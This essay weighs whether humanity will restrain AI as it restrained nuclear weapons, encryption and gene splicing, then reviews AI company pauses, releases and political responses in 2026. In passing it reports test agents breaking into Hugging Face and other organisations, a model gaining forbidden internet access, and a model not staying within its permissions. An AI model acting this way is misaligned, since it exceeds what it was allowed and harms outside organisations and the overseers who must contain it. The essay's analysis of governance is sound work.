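People who expect humanity to restrain AI because it has restrained other dangerous technologies assume that whatever held people back before will do so again. They most often compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics object that the two technologies are too different. Hatz replies that the comparison can still help, since it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good reason to use history when designing policies, but it doesn't support predictions of restraint, which work only if the causes of restraint are similar in both cases.

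### How AI differs from earlier technologies

The table compares AI with three earlier technologies on features that seem to have affected how well people restrained them.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Gene splicing in 1974 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments | Chemical companies | Scientists, mostly with public money | Mostly private companies |
| Commercial value | Small | High, but substitutes were possible | Small at the time | Enormous |
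| Visibility of harm | Immediate and obvious | Hidden until scientists measured the ozone | Feared but not seen | Break-ins are visible, but a gradual loss of control might not be |
| Ease of verification | Large plants and test explosions are hard to hide | Anyone can sample the air | Scientists mostly trusted one another | Inspectors could count chips, but software is easy to copy and hide |
| Number of actors | Nine countries | A limited number of producers | A small field | A few leading companies, with many others not far behind |
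| Could people survive a first disaster? | Yes, as they did in 1945 | Yes, because the damage was slow | Probably | Disputed |

In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. They report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. They add that a government can tell a nuclear power programme from a weapons programme fairly well, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. AI has no such dividing line. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a poison, so a government can't simply ban dangerous systems and allow useful ones.

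A limit on AI is also harder to define. Arms-control inspectors can count warheads, but there is no agreed measure of an AI model's capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate the score in different ways, so their results are hard to compare.

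In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He found that governments can control physical things, such as uranium, much more easily than they can control information.

Encryption is his cautionary example. Until the 1970s almost no one but the American government had a use for it. Then academics with government funding invented public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the funding, and when that failed it used arms-export rules to limit the new methods. It had some success after 1979, when it began to discuss its concerns openly and agreed with universities on a limited review of their research. But banks, online shops and hospitals came to need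 encryption too, and the government dropped most of its export restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996.

Vermeer concludes that the restrictions very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption, but that the determined users who probably worried the agency most got it anyway. The restrictions also led companies to keep weak versions in their products, and researchers were still finding the resulting security flaws in 2023.

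An AI model is a computer file, like encryption software, but training a leading model takes a great deal of specialised equipment, which makes it more like nuclear weapons. Vermeer suggests nuclear-style international controls for AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests looking to genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on rules among themselves. However, a system can start out expensive and become easy to obtain. Klyman and Piliero note that anyone can download many models that are only one generation behind the best, so controls on equipment may delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it.

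### Why AI might be easier to restrain

Training the most capable models requires large numbers of advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. If these two governments agreed on limits, they could hold back most of the leading developers, whereas nuclear restraint depends on nine governments, several of which are enemies.

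AI developers have also had smaller accidents to learn from. The first nuclear weapon used in war destroyed a city, whereas the best-known AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins to computer systems, which alarmed the companies responsible but did far less damage. LeCun's expectation that engineers will correct their mistakes is reasonable as long as the mistakes stay this small.

Competition may encourage caution as well as discourage it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good safety practices help a company recruit staff, and rivals then copy those practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei has an obvious interest in promoting this account,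 but it is plausible. Nothing like it happened with leaded petrol, whose makers profited from playing down the danger.

Deterrence could help too. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues under which each great power could attack the equipment a rival was using to seek dominance through superintelligent AI, so that nobody would gain by trying. This would work only if governments noticed the attempt in time. Such an arrangement would also make their caution depend on other countries' threats, as nuclear deterrence does.

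### Why AI might be harder to restrain

Governments restrained nuclear weapons mainly by not firing them, and unfired weapons could still deter an enemy. A company, however, earns nothing from an unused AI model, so it has a strong reason to deploy each one. The danger may also start before release, since the worst incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing or training their models. Amodei therefore wants the law to require risk assessments before a company trains a new model, uses it internally or releases it. If he is right, people would have to restrain AI before its release, at the stages where they restrained nuclear weapons least.

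Rivals are also very close to one another. Amodei writes, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks. Hatz reports that Toby Ord draws a similar warning from the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies got its secrets despite heavy security, so Ord thinks a leading AI project can't leave its safety work until the end and count on having time for it.

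Careful companies may even make matters worse. Using a model of a technology race, which Hatz summarises, Stafford and colleagues found that safety work can increase total risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. For example, if a safeguard halves the risk from any given system but makes a company confident enough to release systems three times as dangerous, the total risk rises by half.

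The unilateralist's curse applies to AI too, since each additional company that could build a dangerous system makes it more likely that one will. An agreement between the United States and China would reduce this problem, but the Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. Boudreaux and colleagues, in another work that Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while also restricting its access to advanced chips. China could easily see that combination the way Stalin saw the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

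The scarcity of chips is a good reason to think two governments could restrain AI if they wanted to, but it is no evidence that they will want to. Klyman and Piliero observe that governments set up nuclear controls in response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope policymakers will regulate AI without needing a similar catastrophe first.

### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies' behaviour in 2026 tests the claim more directly than any historical comparison can. In February Anthropic moved away from restraint by dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

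In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

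By August people were also debating the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that it called for preparations to slow AI development if necessary. The biologists who wrote about gene splicing in 1974 went further by asking colleagues to stop certain experiments immediately. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the leading companies seemed "sort of paused" that month, although they had no formal agreement.

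This didn't last. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach "Critical", the highest level of danger on its scale for cyber capabilities. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, according to a headline linked from Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

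On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to make AI more capable at a slower rate. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly agreed. Eight days later, one of OpenAI's models gained internet access it was not supposed to have, and the company stopped training its most capable models.

OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had restricted internet access and repaired weaknesses that its own tests had found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not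 verified this. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI also gave up a product, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company would not go ahead with the public release planned for October, after tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Less than two months later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi's *AI #195* lists alongside new models from Anthropic and Google.

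On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted better security and better-behaved models first. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research on making later models more capable.

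### How much restraint this was

Several of these decisions fit the definition of restraint, because the companies could have carried on and had a strong commercial reason to do so. Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged the downside of slowing down. In 2026 people noticed AI misbehaving and stepped in, as optimists such as Schmidt had predicted.

However, OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had got out of control, and they ended once the company believed it had fixed the immediate problem. Engineers in many industries behave like this. The pauses are good evidence that AI companies will stop briefly to make repairs, but weak evidence about what they would do if a repair took years or nobody knew how to make one. The gene-splicing scientists stopped before anyone had been harmed, though much less money was at stake.

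Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Amodei says it was a precaution and the company's February policy would have allowed it to continue if it lacked a significant lead. But Anthropic had just released a new model when it announced the delay, and it is continuing smaller research projects. There may also be a financial motive. The longer UA.News article cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slower pace suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and investors may see a clearer path to profit if the company spends less on the race.

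Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. This is the most important gap in the companies' promises, because a company that paused only when it recognised a danger would not pause for one it had missed.

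OpenAI's release of a model it had rated Critical is harder to classify. The company built something it considered extremely dangerous and then limited who could use its full capabilities, much as governments have done with nuclear weapons. But unlike a missile in a silo, which stays under its owner's control, a restricted AI model is safe only if its safeguards hold against everyone with access. Klyman and Piliero warn that users can cheaply remove common safeguards by training a model a little more.

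Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements. Companies have more reason to publicise a pause than to reveal that they considered one and decided against it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, which could help. Zvi welcomes the promise but thinks neither company has fully kept it, partly because they want to protect commercial secrets.

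### Governments and a joint slowdown

According to a report summarised by Fudan University, an AI laboratory that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. The report proposes that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, with effective checks on whether they have done so.

American companies may not be free to agree on a slowdown among themselves, because competition law could treat it as collusion. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. The companies' suppliers also have a reason to object. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of its money from AI equipment, does not think the industry needs to slow down.

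President Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown within two days of Amodei's September essay. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*) and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his position mainly to a wish to stay ahead of China, and thinks significant safety laws are unlikely before a major incident.

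The Trump administration has taken some precautions that don't require anyone to slow down. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on safety checks. Hotlines and safety locks were also useful during the Cold War, but they did not stop the arms race.

Both companies asked for limits again on 30 November. Amodei wants Congress to let the government block the training or release of models that don't meet safety standards. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's leaders, proposes limiting how far a superintelligent system's abilities could exceed people's, and raising the limit as safety methods improve. UA.News notes that it does not say what role the government should play or what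 would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton thinks they could pass an AI safety law (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). They would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.
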